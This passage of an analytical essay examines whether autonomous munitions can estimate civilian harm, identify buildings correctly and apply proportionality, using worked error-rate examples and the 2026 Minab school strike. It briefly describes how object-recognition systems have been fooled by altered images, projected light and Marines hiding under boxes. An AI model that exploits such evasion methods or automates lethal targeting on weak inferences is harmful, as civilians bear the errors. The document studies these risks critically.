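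Thorne hoped that computer vision would close the gap. One study he cites used 50 million street images from 200 American cities to predict residents' incomes and other characteristics from the cars parked outside. Another tracked more than 100 million walks through crowded train stations. Both studied settled populations in places with many cameras, and a besieged town has neither. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and a current model could probably infer a good deal from washing lines, generators or fresh tyre tracks. These would still be inferences, though, and a better model doesn't help if no sensor has picked up any trace of the people in a cellar.

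Lewis and Ilachinski found that in most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers had not predicted any civilian harm when they decided to strike. Software that makes the same estimate faster, but from the same population figures, would make the same mistakes.

Zając's standard is that software could perform "on par with human analysts, if not much better". It probably can for this part of the estimate, since the analysts also take their densities from a table. But matching the analysts is reassuring only if the analysts are good, and there is no public evidence that they are.

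Researchers could measure the error without an attack. They could pick buildings at random in areas with displaced or besieged populations, have the software predict how many people are inside each one at a given hour, and ask local staff to count. They would learn how far the predictions miss in ordinary cases and, more usefully, how often a building with a low prediction is full. Conditions close to the fighting would be the most important to sample, but also the hardest.

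### Changes since the last look

A collateral damage estimate reflects conditions at the time it is made, but the attack may follow days or weeks later. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard tool for checking whether anything had changed in between. They proposed two software checks, and CNA, the research organisation that published their report, considered both promising places to start.

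The alert for a changed scene would compare the images used for the estimate with images taken shortly before the strike. The alert for passers-by would use object recognition to watch the area around the target. This would help because drone operators often zoom in just before a strike and miss people walking into the danger area from outside the picture. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch back to a wide view before deciding, but a program could watch the wide view all the time.

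Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The crew mistook the driver of a car, an aid worker, for a suicide bomber, and the missile hit a courtyard where a family was present. An alert about the family, combined with an automatic pause, might have given the crew time to reconsider. This is reasoning after the event, not a test, and the alert alone would not have corrected the belief that the driver was a bomber.

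Error is easier to measure for people who walk into view than for people indoors. Testers can have volunteers walk into view at known times and record how many the software misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone walks into the danger area in 10 of 100 attacks. A detector that catches the person in 9 of those 10 attacks and raises a false alarm in a fifth of the other 90 would raise 27 alarms, 18 of them false.

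| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters (10 attacks) | 9 | 1 |
| Nobody enters (90 attacks) | 18 | 72 |

A crew can check each alarm by looking again. An autonomous weapon with no link to its operators can't ask anyone to check, so it must either treat all 27 alarms as real and call off 18 attacks needlessly, or use a less sensitive detector and miss more people.

### What the published models compute

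Academic researchers have gone further than the military's tools and tried to model the legal judgment as well. Their models do surprisingly little estimating.

Maathuis, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, a conference paper from 2026, uses a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each of which represents a local decision about an attack. The model runs as follows:

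1. Each cell draws a random level of civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage (low, medium or high), and a yes or no for damage to civilian objects.
2. A table based on expert opinion converts each combination into a verdict, proportionate or disproportionate.
3. In each of 20 rounds, every cell adopts the verdict of the majority of its eight neighbours, or keeps its own if they are tied.

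Maathuis runs this once with physical harm only and once with psychological harm included. According to the paper's text, the share of proportionate verdicts falls from 49.0 to 2.2 percent with physical harm only and from 46.5 to 6.1 percent with psychological harm included. Maathuis concludes that including psychological harm makes proportionate verdicts more resilient. But in a table in the same paper, the shares rise from 62.8 to 93.6 percent and from 59.9 to 88.1 percent, so including psychological harm leaves fewer proportionate verdicts. The two sets of results cannot both be right. The table looks more believable, because a majority rule should enlarge an existing majority.

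This has little bearing on which parts of the estimate can be automated. Harm is a random draw in the model, so the model doesn't predict what a weapon would do to anyone. An attack also doesn't become proportionate because neighbouring commanders approved theirs, though the majority rule might describe how opinions spread between units.

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) covers attacks on an enemy's AI systems. The model is an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and relations to which a program can apply rules. Maathuis and Cools demonstrate it on a hypothetical cyberattack against a military decision system that shares its computers with civilian emergency services. One rule marks the attack as a collateral risk because the enemy's data have a quality score of 0.45, below the cutoff of 0.5. Another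 requires measures to reduce the harm because the probability of damage is 0.81, above the cutoff of 0.75, and the severity is "severe". The program therefore recommends measures such as delaying the attack until the civilian systems can be disconnected.

This design lets an investigator see later exactly which values triggered which rule. But 0.45 and 0.81 are part of the invented case, and in a real attack, working out the 0.81 would be the difficult part.

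The most complete design is older. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper from 2022, propose a targeting system made of separate modules. One module lists the available attacks, and another predicts the possible results of each with their probabilities. A third scores every result for military advantage and for civilian harm, using a function that it has learned from examples scored by people. The system then calculates an average weighted by probability. In simplified notation, for an attack $d$ in a situation $S$:

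$$\text{expected harm}(d) = \sum_r P(r \mid d, S) \times h(r)$$

Here $r$ runs over the possible results and $h(r)$ is the learned score for harm. The system then removes any attack that fails one of the explicit legal tests, which include a test for excessive harm, and ranks the rest by military advantage.

Attacks with the same average harm can carry very different risks. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of hurting nobody and a 10 percent chance of hurting 30 people, the expected harm is 3 people. An attack certain to hurt 3 people has the same expected harm, but many commanders would want to know which one they were approving.

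Kwik and colleagues use neural networks that nobody can fully inspect for the predictions, and plain rules that people can follow for the legal tests. This division is reasonable, but it puts the transparency where it is least needed, because comparing a number with a limit is easy to follow in any system. If the network predicts two deaths and the weapon kills forty people, investigators will want to know why the prediction was so low, and they won't be able to fully inspect the network to find out.

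The three authors did not build the system, and they say some of its functions may be very difficult to build. They only outline how one might verify it, with statistical tests of accuracy for the predictions and formal and legal checks for the rules. Neither they nor Maathuis, writing alone or with Cools, compared a model's output with a real strike. These papers show that a programmer can write down the structure of the judgment, but they offer no evidence that a machine can estimate the numbers correctly.

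### What could run on a small munition

Most of Zając's evidence concerns software that helps headquarters staff, but his conclusion is about the weapon. He writes only that machines could in principle be capable of the estimate at some point. A headquarters has analysts, image archives and perhaps days of surveillance, whereas a loitering munition has a camera or another sensor, a small computer, whatever its crew loaded before launch, and a few minutes or hours in the air.

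The simplest thing to load is a map of areas the weapon must not strike. The weapon measures the distance from its aimpoint to the nearest such area, and does not dive if that distance is smaller than the radius of its effects plus the uncertainty about its own position. With an effects radius of 30 metres and an uncertainty of 10, it would need 40 metres of clearance. If jamming disrupted its satellite navigation and the uncertainty grew to 150 metres, it would need 180, which would rule out most targets in a town. (These numbers are invented too.) The check needs very little computing power, and engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone uses the weapon.

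Counting people live is harder but plausible, since the drones in Operation Spiderweb already carried software that recognised objects. The count is a minimum because it leaves out anyone under a roof, behind a wall or outside the frame, which shrinks as the weapon dives. People may be present even when the count is zero, so it would be a mistake to use it as the estimate. It makes more sense to use the count as a veto, so that the weapon doesn't strike if the camera detects people near the target who may be civilians.

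Even for a full estimate, the American casualty formula needs only multiplication and addition. A munition carries only one warhead, so it needs a few radii rather than the tables for a whole arsenal. Staff could even calculate the expected casualties for every point in the search area at every hour and load the results, so that the weapon would only have to look up the estimate.

The weapon cannot do the continuing work of finding out who is there. If it combines the stored estimates with the live veto, it has current information about people in the open, but its information about buildings dates from the staff's last check. It would miss people who went indoors after that check, and they may be the ones most at risk when the fighting comes close.

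Zając suggests a compromise for cases where jamming or limited bandwidth prevents remote control but short messages can still get through. The weapon would send its estimate to the commander as a number, and the commander would decide and reply yes or no, which takes almost no bandwidth. But because the weapon would need a person's permission, that attack would not be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The arrangement would also fail under complete jamming, when an army has the strongest reason to want autonomy.

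He also suggests making the estimate matter less by using weapons so precise, and with such a small area of effect, that they could not cause excessive harm unless they malfunctioned or hit the wrong thing. That seems right for a small warhead used against a radar in an empty field, where the on-board estimate could be very crude.

The American tools that DOT&E describes are for planners. Forces received two new versions of the targeting package in fiscal 2025, and the developers planned a cloud-based version for 2026. This is good evidence that headquarters use partly automated estimation every day, but it doesn't show whether any munition in service makes or checks an estimate by itself.

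### Whether the numbers create false confidence

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects to turning such judgments into numbers. Dorsey is writing about software that advises commanders, not about autonomous weapons, and accepts that such software can sometimes help protect civilians, but worries that casualty models and similar tools give an illusion of precision. A commander under time pressure may defer to the figure, stop thinking about what it leaves out, and approve a strike that the algorithm appears to justify but the law forbids. Thorne, who is far more enthusiastic about the technology, also fears that commanders might start to treat a probability as a certainty, conclude that strikes carry little risk, and order more of them.

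One reply is that commanders form an expectation with or without a number, as the planners of the west Mosul strike did. An investigator can compare a recorded figure with the outcome, which is difficult to do with an impression. People also skew their estimates. Zając imagines a pilot with a fixed limit on civilian harm who wants the strike to go ahead and, perhaps without realising it, lowers the estimate until it falls within the limit. Software that compares an estimate with a limit has no such motive, although the people who choose its inputs may.

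This is a good defence of having numbers, but it doesn't deal with false precision. In the earlier example of the school, the staff's figure for a night attack was 2 when the true one could have been 52. A staff that reports only the 2 leaves out the most important thing it knew, that it had no recent information about the school. The obvious remedy is to report a range.

With a one-shot autonomous weapon, no commander sees the figure before the strike, so nobody can trust it too much or doubt it. Any caution has to be in the rule that the weapon follows. If the limit were 10 casualties, a weapon that used the single figure of 2 would attack, while one that used the top of the range would not. Using the top of the range would also rule out many attacks that would have hurt nobody, and an army might find such a weapon close to useless in a town. To set the range sensibly, designers would have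 to know how far such estimates are usually wrong, but nobody appears to have published that for the number of people in a building.

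## When a building is mistaken for a factory

A collateral damage estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Suppose an army sends a one-shot autonomous weapon to find and destroy an arms factory in an industrial suburb. The weapon circles, matches a long, low building with a loading bay to its target profile, and dives. The building is an old warehouse where forty people live. Armed forces have made the same kind of mistake when people chose the targets, most recently at a school in Iran in February 2026.

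If a weapon mistakes a building for a factory, its estimate of collateral damage will be badly wrong because it assumes an attack on a factory. This is true even if the weapon uses the right radius for its warhead, the right distance to every neighbouring house, and correct arithmetic.

### What the label decides

Once the weapon has labelled the building a factory, that label determines the estimate of how many people are inside. The staff's casualty formula might give 2 people for a factory at night and 40 for a dwelling of the same size.

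The label also determines the expected military advantage. Destroying an arms factory may cut the enemy's supply of shells for months, while destroying a dwelling gains nothing. The label also determines whether the attacker may strike the building at all, since a factory that makes weapons is a military objective and a dwelling normally isn't.

Mistaking a building for a factory makes the expected harm look smaller than it is, the gain look larger, and the target look lawful, all of which favour the attack. Comparing the harm with the gain won't expose the mistake, because both estimates rely on the same wrong label. A check has to use other information, such as a recent report from someone who has seen people living there.

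### How often a match would be right

The risk of this mistake depends on how well the weapon recognises factories and how rare factories are. In an example with invented numbers, the search area contains 1,000 buildings of similar size and shape, of which 20 are arms factories and the rest are dwellings. The recogniser correctly accepts 95 percent of the factories and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the dwellings.

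| | Accepted as a factory | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Dwellings | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 matches are factories. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the recogniser's error rates with the share of factories in the area:

$$P(\text{factory} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28$$

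A weapon that dives on the first match it finds therefore has about a 28 percent chance of hitting a factory, even though its manufacturer could truthfully say that it classifies 95 percent of buildings correctly.

Assume that a strike kills or injures everyone in the building. An estimate that trusts the label predicts 2 casualties at night. An estimate that allows for error is

$$\frac{19 \times 2 + 49 \times 40}{68} \approx 29$$

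Each strike would hurt either 2 people or 40, with 40 more likely and an average of about 29. If the army launched enough weapons to hit all 68 matches, it would destroy 19 factories and cause 1,998 casualties. That is about 105 casualties for each factory destroyed, while the staff would have expected 2.

The wrong label can even make a precaution dangerous. Suppose the factory has 60 workers inside during the day and each dwelling has 10 people at home.

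| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties if the building is a factory | 60 | 2 |
| Casualties if it is a dwelling | 10 | 40 |
| Estimate that trusts the label | 60 | 2 |
| Estimate that allows for error | 24 | 29 |

Staff who trust the "factory" label will order a night attack to spare the workers. But if the building could be housing, night is the more dangerous time to attack, because that is when residents are at home.

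If the recogniser wrongly accepted only 0.5 percent of the dwellings, a tenfold improvement, about 80 percent of its matches would be factories and the night estimate would fall to about 10. Good intelligence work before activation could lower the estimate further. If intelligence officers narrowed the search to 40 buildings, half of them factories, the original recogniser would accept 19 factories and 1 dwelling, and the estimate would be about 4.

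Launching a second weapon to confirm the first one's match would probably not help much, because two copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If one mistakes a converted warehouse for a factory, the other probably will too. If their errors were independent, only two or three of the 980 dwellings would be accepted by both.

The 20 may be the hardest number to find in practice, because the share of buildings in an enemy suburb that are factories is an intelligence estimate. An army that knew exactly where the factories were would have less need for a weapon that searches for them. Engineers can at least measure a recogniser's error rates on a test range, though perhaps not very well.

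### Why the residents are not collateral damage

Strictly, collateral damage is harm to civilians and civilian objects in an attack on a lawful target. Harm to the forty residents doesn't fit that definition, because the weapon attacked their building, which was never a lawful target.

The proportionality rule applies only once the attacker has a military objective to attack. A staff that arrives at the figure of 29 is therefore not allowed to justify the attack by weighing that figure against the value of a factory. A preset harm limit of 30 would not make the attack lawful either. The figure is useful as a warning, and the proper response is to verify the target better or not to launch.

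The presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I is also an obstacle to attacking the building. The Protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, but a 72 percent chance that the building is a dwelling surely counts as doubt.

Doubt about whether a building is a factory may go unnoticed. Image recognition software usually gives each match a score, and a programmer could implement the legal presumption as a minimum score. But a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95 percent chance that the building is a factory, particularly if factories are much rarer in the search area than in the training images. The weapon might score all 49 dwellings above the minimum and so never apply the presumption.

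### Why a factory is harder to recognise than a tank

A tank is military by nature, whoever is in it, and it has a distinctive shape. A military radar emits a signal that few civilian devices resemble. A target profile can describe both quite well, although an object that matches the profile can still be a decoy or a wreck.

A factory usually becomes a military objective because of what people make inside it, but an overhead camera shows only the roof. Of two identical halls side by side, one may produce tractor parts and the other shell casings. A purpose-built munitions plant, with blast walls and widely spaced stores, would be easier to recognise, and some lawyers might call it military by nature. But a workshop that has switched from making furniture to making drones may look the same as before.

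Factories, depots and barracks can change character over months or years, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Iranian school strike.

The designers of a factory profile would therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as lorries at night, heavy power lines or heat from the roof, all of which a bakery can also have. Similar guesswork has gone into software that picks out people. Legal scholar Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* describes targeting systems that treat frequent changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a fighter. ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapons systems.) People choose these signs, so their assumptions are built into the weapon.

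The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would rule out most attacks of this kind. An army that wants its weapons to search for factories would have to show that their recogniser can identify a building's use, which is much harder than telling a tank from a lorry.

### What is known about machine errors

The most concrete public figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in satellite images, video and radar data. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

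Those figures are old by the standards of machine vision, and comparable ones for newer versions do not appear to be public. They also can't be used in the calculation above, because a single accuracy rate doesn't show how often the software mistakes a harmless object for a target. And they measure object recognition, which is easier than working out what happens inside a building.

The conditions that cause errors are better documented than the error rates. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys, and adds that the weather can abruptly change the landscape in deserts such as western Iraq. The Ukrainian drone developer Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Missed targets are a serious weakness for an army, but the danger to residents comes from false matches, which both sources cover in less detail.

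Software can also fail when people behave in ways it has not encountered. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect Marines. The system missed all eight, including some who somersaulted, some who hid under a cardboard box, and one who pretended to be a fir tree.

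*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes stranger failures. Researchers made small changes to images and got software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Others used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and an AI system mistook it for a speed limit sign. A human would not make these errors, and Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person should stay involved as a "fail-safe".

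Images designed to fool recognition software are a good argument against trusting a recogniser's average score, but the argument has limited force here because a converted warehouse can fool the software by accident. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake, because the outside of the building doesn't show its use. A person who sees only the weapon's video would therefore be a weak fail-safe, much weaker than one who has other information, such as a neighbour's report.

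Current frontier models would probably do better than the systems of 2022, but it is less clear whether a small munition could carry anything comparable. Crootof reports that in early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon its Claude models were not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. Stronger models have come out since, so that judgment may be out of date, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

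Better models are still hard to test. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* cites a report's warning that real battlefields will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and check a system. Bo makes the same point about accuracy rates, which describe performance on one sample and may not hold in new circumstances. The most useful test of factory recognition would use recent images of ordinary buildings in a damaged, partly evacuated city. The testers would need to know who was in each building and should report false matches separately from missed factories.

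### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security puts the death toll at at least 165. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump said in June that he didn't think they were.

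The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the nearby watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Its walls were blue and pink. US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target.

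The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

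The estimate of harm would have failed as in the factory example. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school, but Just Security points out that an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected very little civilian harm, and the attack would then have passed the proportionality test on its face.

People chose the target at Minab, and the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, so the attack is not evidence about how often autonomous weapons misidentify buildings. It does show that a wrong label can go uncorrected in an organisation with trained analysts, lawyers and commanders, and that repeating an attack doesn't correct it. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit. It is still not known whether anyone reassessed the target between the strikes. Several one-shot weapons with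 the same profile could also repeat an error.

The role of software at Minab is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless somebody compared new satellite images with old ones. In September 2026, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed American reports that Pentagon investigators had also found too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

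These accounts are compatible. Even if the software didn't pick the school, people could have relied on it for a check it wasn't making. But the public story still rests mostly on leaks. The Pentagon told Reuters in July that its investigation was continuing. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon planned in October to withhold the report until after the midterm elections.

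Two details about the site could confuse the legal question. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school may still have been affiliated with the Guard's navy. Neither by itself makes a school a military objective. If the missiles had been aimed at a launcher next door and the blast had killed pupils, those deaths would have been collateral damage. But according to the leaks, the school building itself was on the target list.

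Automation might have prevented this strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. The school had been online for years, so this check would probably have caught the mistake. The image comparison that Lewis and Ilachinski propose might have caught it too. They also propose an alert for when the vehicle a crew is tracking is no longer the one it started with. An army could run all these checks before it loads a list of forbidden sites into a one-shot weapon. The checks would be less likely to protect people living in a warehouse, who have no website and may not have painted the walls.

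### How often people make the same mistake

Minab is one of many such cases. Stewart and Ali cite a letter in which US senators recalled that American forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, killing more than 400 civilians. In 1999 the United States hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. Crootof attributes the strike partly to confirmation bias among the crew.

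Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, far more than either figure for Iraq and Syria (4 and 17 percent). The wars and the methods differ, and the definitions may too. *“Mistakes” in War*, for instance, counts misidentified targets separately from strikes where the crew failed to detect civilians or where civilians arrived after the weapon's release.

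These percentages give the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification, not the error rate, which is the share of all identifications that were wrong. A comparison with a machine requires the error rate. If a force identified 10,000 targets and got 50 wrong, its error rate would be 0.5 percent, even if those 50 mistakes accounted for half the harm to civilians.

Some of the worst errors involve both a person and a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the aircraft with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the icon despite contrary data. The crew could have questioned the icon, but nobody sees how a one-shot autonomous weapon has labelled its target before it strikes.

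### When a mistake is honest

It makes no difference to the residents whether the attacker believed the building was a factory. That belief makes some legal difference, though lawyers disagree about how much.

Just Security interprets the duty to attack only military objectives as requiring that the target actually be one, so a strike on a dwelling breaks the rule even if everyone involved sincerely believed the target was military. The United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith as enough, because commanders can only act on what they know. The dispute is then whether the belief was reasonable. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the Minab strike with that duty because current images of a fixed building were available.

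Criminal liability is much harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. A mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that if nobody involved knew the building was a school. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law would be more realistic, because it covers negligence.

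If the staff in the example had worked out that only 28 percent of matches would be factories, the commander who launched the weapon could hardly claim to have reasonably believed it would hit one. If nobody had done the calculation, that would look like a failure to verify. The mistake would be more excusable if careful tests and a narrow search area had made a false match very unlikely. A court would probably want to see the test results, because much depends on what the army knew about the weapon's error rate at launch.

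*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, a study of state responsibility, argues that the law of war was unclear about the effect of mistakes before AI, and that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. Crootof is less confident that this helps the victims. If there is no internationally wrongful act, the state isn't responsible, and neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental harm. Crootof proposes compensating civilians whether or not anyone committed a crime. That would help the families in the warehouse, who would otherwise have to prove that the mistake was unreasonable.

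### Whether human error excuses machine error

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people bomb the wrong buildings too. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a version of this argument in 2023, and Bo's article responds to it. As Bo presents it, Heller expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately because they lack negative emotions and the cognitive biases that mislead soldiers. He also points out that a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime. A lack of accountability for machines is therefore a special concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists for people.

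Bogosian, a former artillery soldier writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that armies will replace people with machines only once the machines are competent, and that the machines will then probably be at least as good as people at avoiding errors. This argument has some merit, because a weapon that hits a dwelling by mistake is wasted. But the incentive to avoid such mistakes weakens as weapons become cheaper. If destroying a factory is worth a hundred cheap drones to an army, it may accept seven in ten of them hitting the wrong buildings, despite the harm to the people inside.

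Bo first replies to Heller that nobody has the figures for the comparison. Secrecy surrounds military targeting, there are no good statistics on human error, and states haven't agreed on how much error they would tolerate from a machine. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* gives an example of how poor the records are. Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether a strike that killed a civilian had used AI-assisted targeting. It had also found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate. A military needs to know which of its strikes involved AI to calculate separate error rates for strikes with and without it.

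This is an equally strong argument against the claim that machines are already better than people and the claim that they are worse. People did better than machines in the Maven figures, which are a rough benchmark, but the figures are too old and too narrow to settle which is better.

Second, Bo argues that comparing humans with machines is itself a mistake, because most errors involve both. Programmers choose the target profile, workers label the training images, and software then shapes what operators believe. Bo cites reports that staff using Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected fighters, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. Minab fits this account too, since the reviewers made an error that the disconnected databases had made very likely.

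Researchers could still compare whole procedures. They could give one team of analysts a set of buildings whose use is known, give another team the same buildings plus the software, and let the autonomous weapon's recogniser work alone after a staff has set its profile and search area. They would then count the dwellings misidentified as factories under each procedure. All three procedures would still involve human choices, but an army would at least know which one endangers fewer people.

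Such a test wouldn't answer Bo's further objection that telling civilian objects from military ones takes judgment about context as well as classification. This objection is more convincing for a factory than for a radar. To decide whether a workshop contributes to the enemy's war effort, an analyst may need to know who its customers are. The analyst can sometimes find that out, but a weapon in flight has only the data its crew loaded and what its sensors detect.

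Bo accepts that an accountability gap already exists for human mistakes but does not treat it as inevitable. Courts could look at the whole system, including the programmers and the officials who approved the weapon, and ask whether the risk to civilians was foreseeable. Bo warns against copying aviation, where investigators often blamed the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the factory example, the equivalent would be blaming the launch crew for a false-match rate nobody had told them about.

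A weapon that destroys itself also makes it harder for investigators to find out what went wrong. At Minab there was an old database entry, a note from 2019 and a series of dated satellite images, but a one-shot weapon may leave only fragments. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for autonomous weapons to record and securely store information about each engagement, so that inspectors can later check the operators' role. A one-shot weapon would have to transmit its last images and match score before impact, or carry a recorder that survives the explosion. If jamming blocks the transmission and the recorder burns, the army may never learn that the building was not a factory, and the next weapon will carry the same profile.

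## Whether civilian harm can be weighed against military advantage by a preset rule

Suppose a one-shot autonomous weapon has correctly identified an enemy tank and reliably estimated that striking it would kill one civilian. Someone still has to judge whether that death would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying the tank, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't settle this. Investigators can later compare the estimate with what happened, but no later event can prove whether a death was excessive.

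Zając, who would let software estimate civilian harm, accepts that software could not weigh that harm against military advantage without something like human intelligence. He proposes that people make this judgment before launch and give the weapon a preset harm limit, so that it only has to compare its estimate with the limit. Critics reply that a number chosen in advance can't replace the judgment.

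### Why weighing is harder than estimating

The military advantage of a strike depends on plans that are not available to the weapon, and often not to the soldier either. Zając gives the example of a tank that blocks a road. Destroying it matters a great deal if the commander has chosen that road as the main route of an offensive, and much less if the offensive will take another road. No sensor could detect this difference, because the tank looks the same in both cases.

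Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an advantage. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I recognises only ground gained and damage to the enemy's armed forces. But *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018) cites a claims commission that found an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station proportionate, partly because Ethiopia meant it to pressure Eritrea to accept a ceasefire.

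Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The legal scholars Newton and May, whom Winter quotes, suggest expressing the value of a target in lives saved wherever possible. That works in a case Zając discusses. An American captain under fire had two wounded men to evacuate, and he fired missiles at a house he knew contained a mother and child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a state must weigh its soldiers' lives and those of enemy civilians roughly equally, so killing two to save two would be acceptable. Few strikes are this simple. A tank in a depot may kill nobody for a month, or it may join an attack that kills hundreds. Civilian harm also includes injuries and lost homes, which are hard to compare even with deaths. Zając remarks that we would take it as a sign of insanity if someone would make seven families homeless to save a life, but not eight.

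"Excessive" has no agreed threshold either. The Rome Statute makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive", which leaves doubtful cases unpunished. The legal philosopher Adil Haque would instead forbid any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. A programmer has to choose between these approaches because the software must also produce an answer in doubtful cases.

Winter is more optimistic about calculation. On this view the proportionality rule is already utilitarian, so states could adapt Jeremy Bentham's method of adding up pleasures and pains. People would define the gains and harms, and the machine would do the sums. One merit of the proposal is that states which count the advantage of a whole operation would also have to count the long-term harm to civilians. But the sums only work once somebody has fixed an exchange rate:

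$$\text{strike only if } H \le k \times A$$

Here $H$ is the estimated harm, $A$ is the military advantage on some scale, and $k$ is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The law gives no value for $k$. Winter shows that officials have been reluctant to set such rates even for driverless cars. A German commission allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but it declined to write general rules for choosing between lives. It wanted the car to return control to the driver in those cases. A one-shot weapon cannot return control to an operator if its radio link is jammed.

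### Tables of harm and advantage

Wright (2012), a former legal adviser to an American general in Iraq, tried to give military lawyers a clearer standard in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*. According to Zając, Wright's table grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. An attack with a substantial advantage and marginal harm is clearly proportionate, and one with a marginal advantage and substantial harm is clearly excessive. If the grades are equal, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency.

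Wright's table is for people, who grade both the harm and the advantage themselves. To use it in a weapon, staff would have to grade the advantage before launch and define each grade of harm as a range of numbers. Suppose they define marginal harm as up to 1 casualty, moderate as 2 to 5, and substantial as 6 or more, and forbid the weapon to strike if the harm has a higher grade than the advantage. The table then becomes a list of casualty limits, such as at most 5 for a moderate advantage.

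| Advantage, as graded by the staff | Highest estimate at which the weapon may strike |
|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 |
| Moderate | 5 |
| Substantial | No limit |

The last row is dangerous because six casualties and 600 both count as "substantial", so a substantial military advantage would permit either. A lawyer would notice the problem, but a weapon would need an additional numerical limit to stop it from attacking.

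The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a finer table in 2009, with five grades on one side and four on the other. A weapon would use it in the same way. People would define every grade and supply the grade of advantage, and the weapon would look up the combination that fits its estimate of harm. Zając objects that both tables only move the vagueness from one word to another, since users now have to argue about what "moderate" means instead of "excessive". The objection is right, though a table may still help two officers who share its definitions reach the same answer.

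### A limit for one named target

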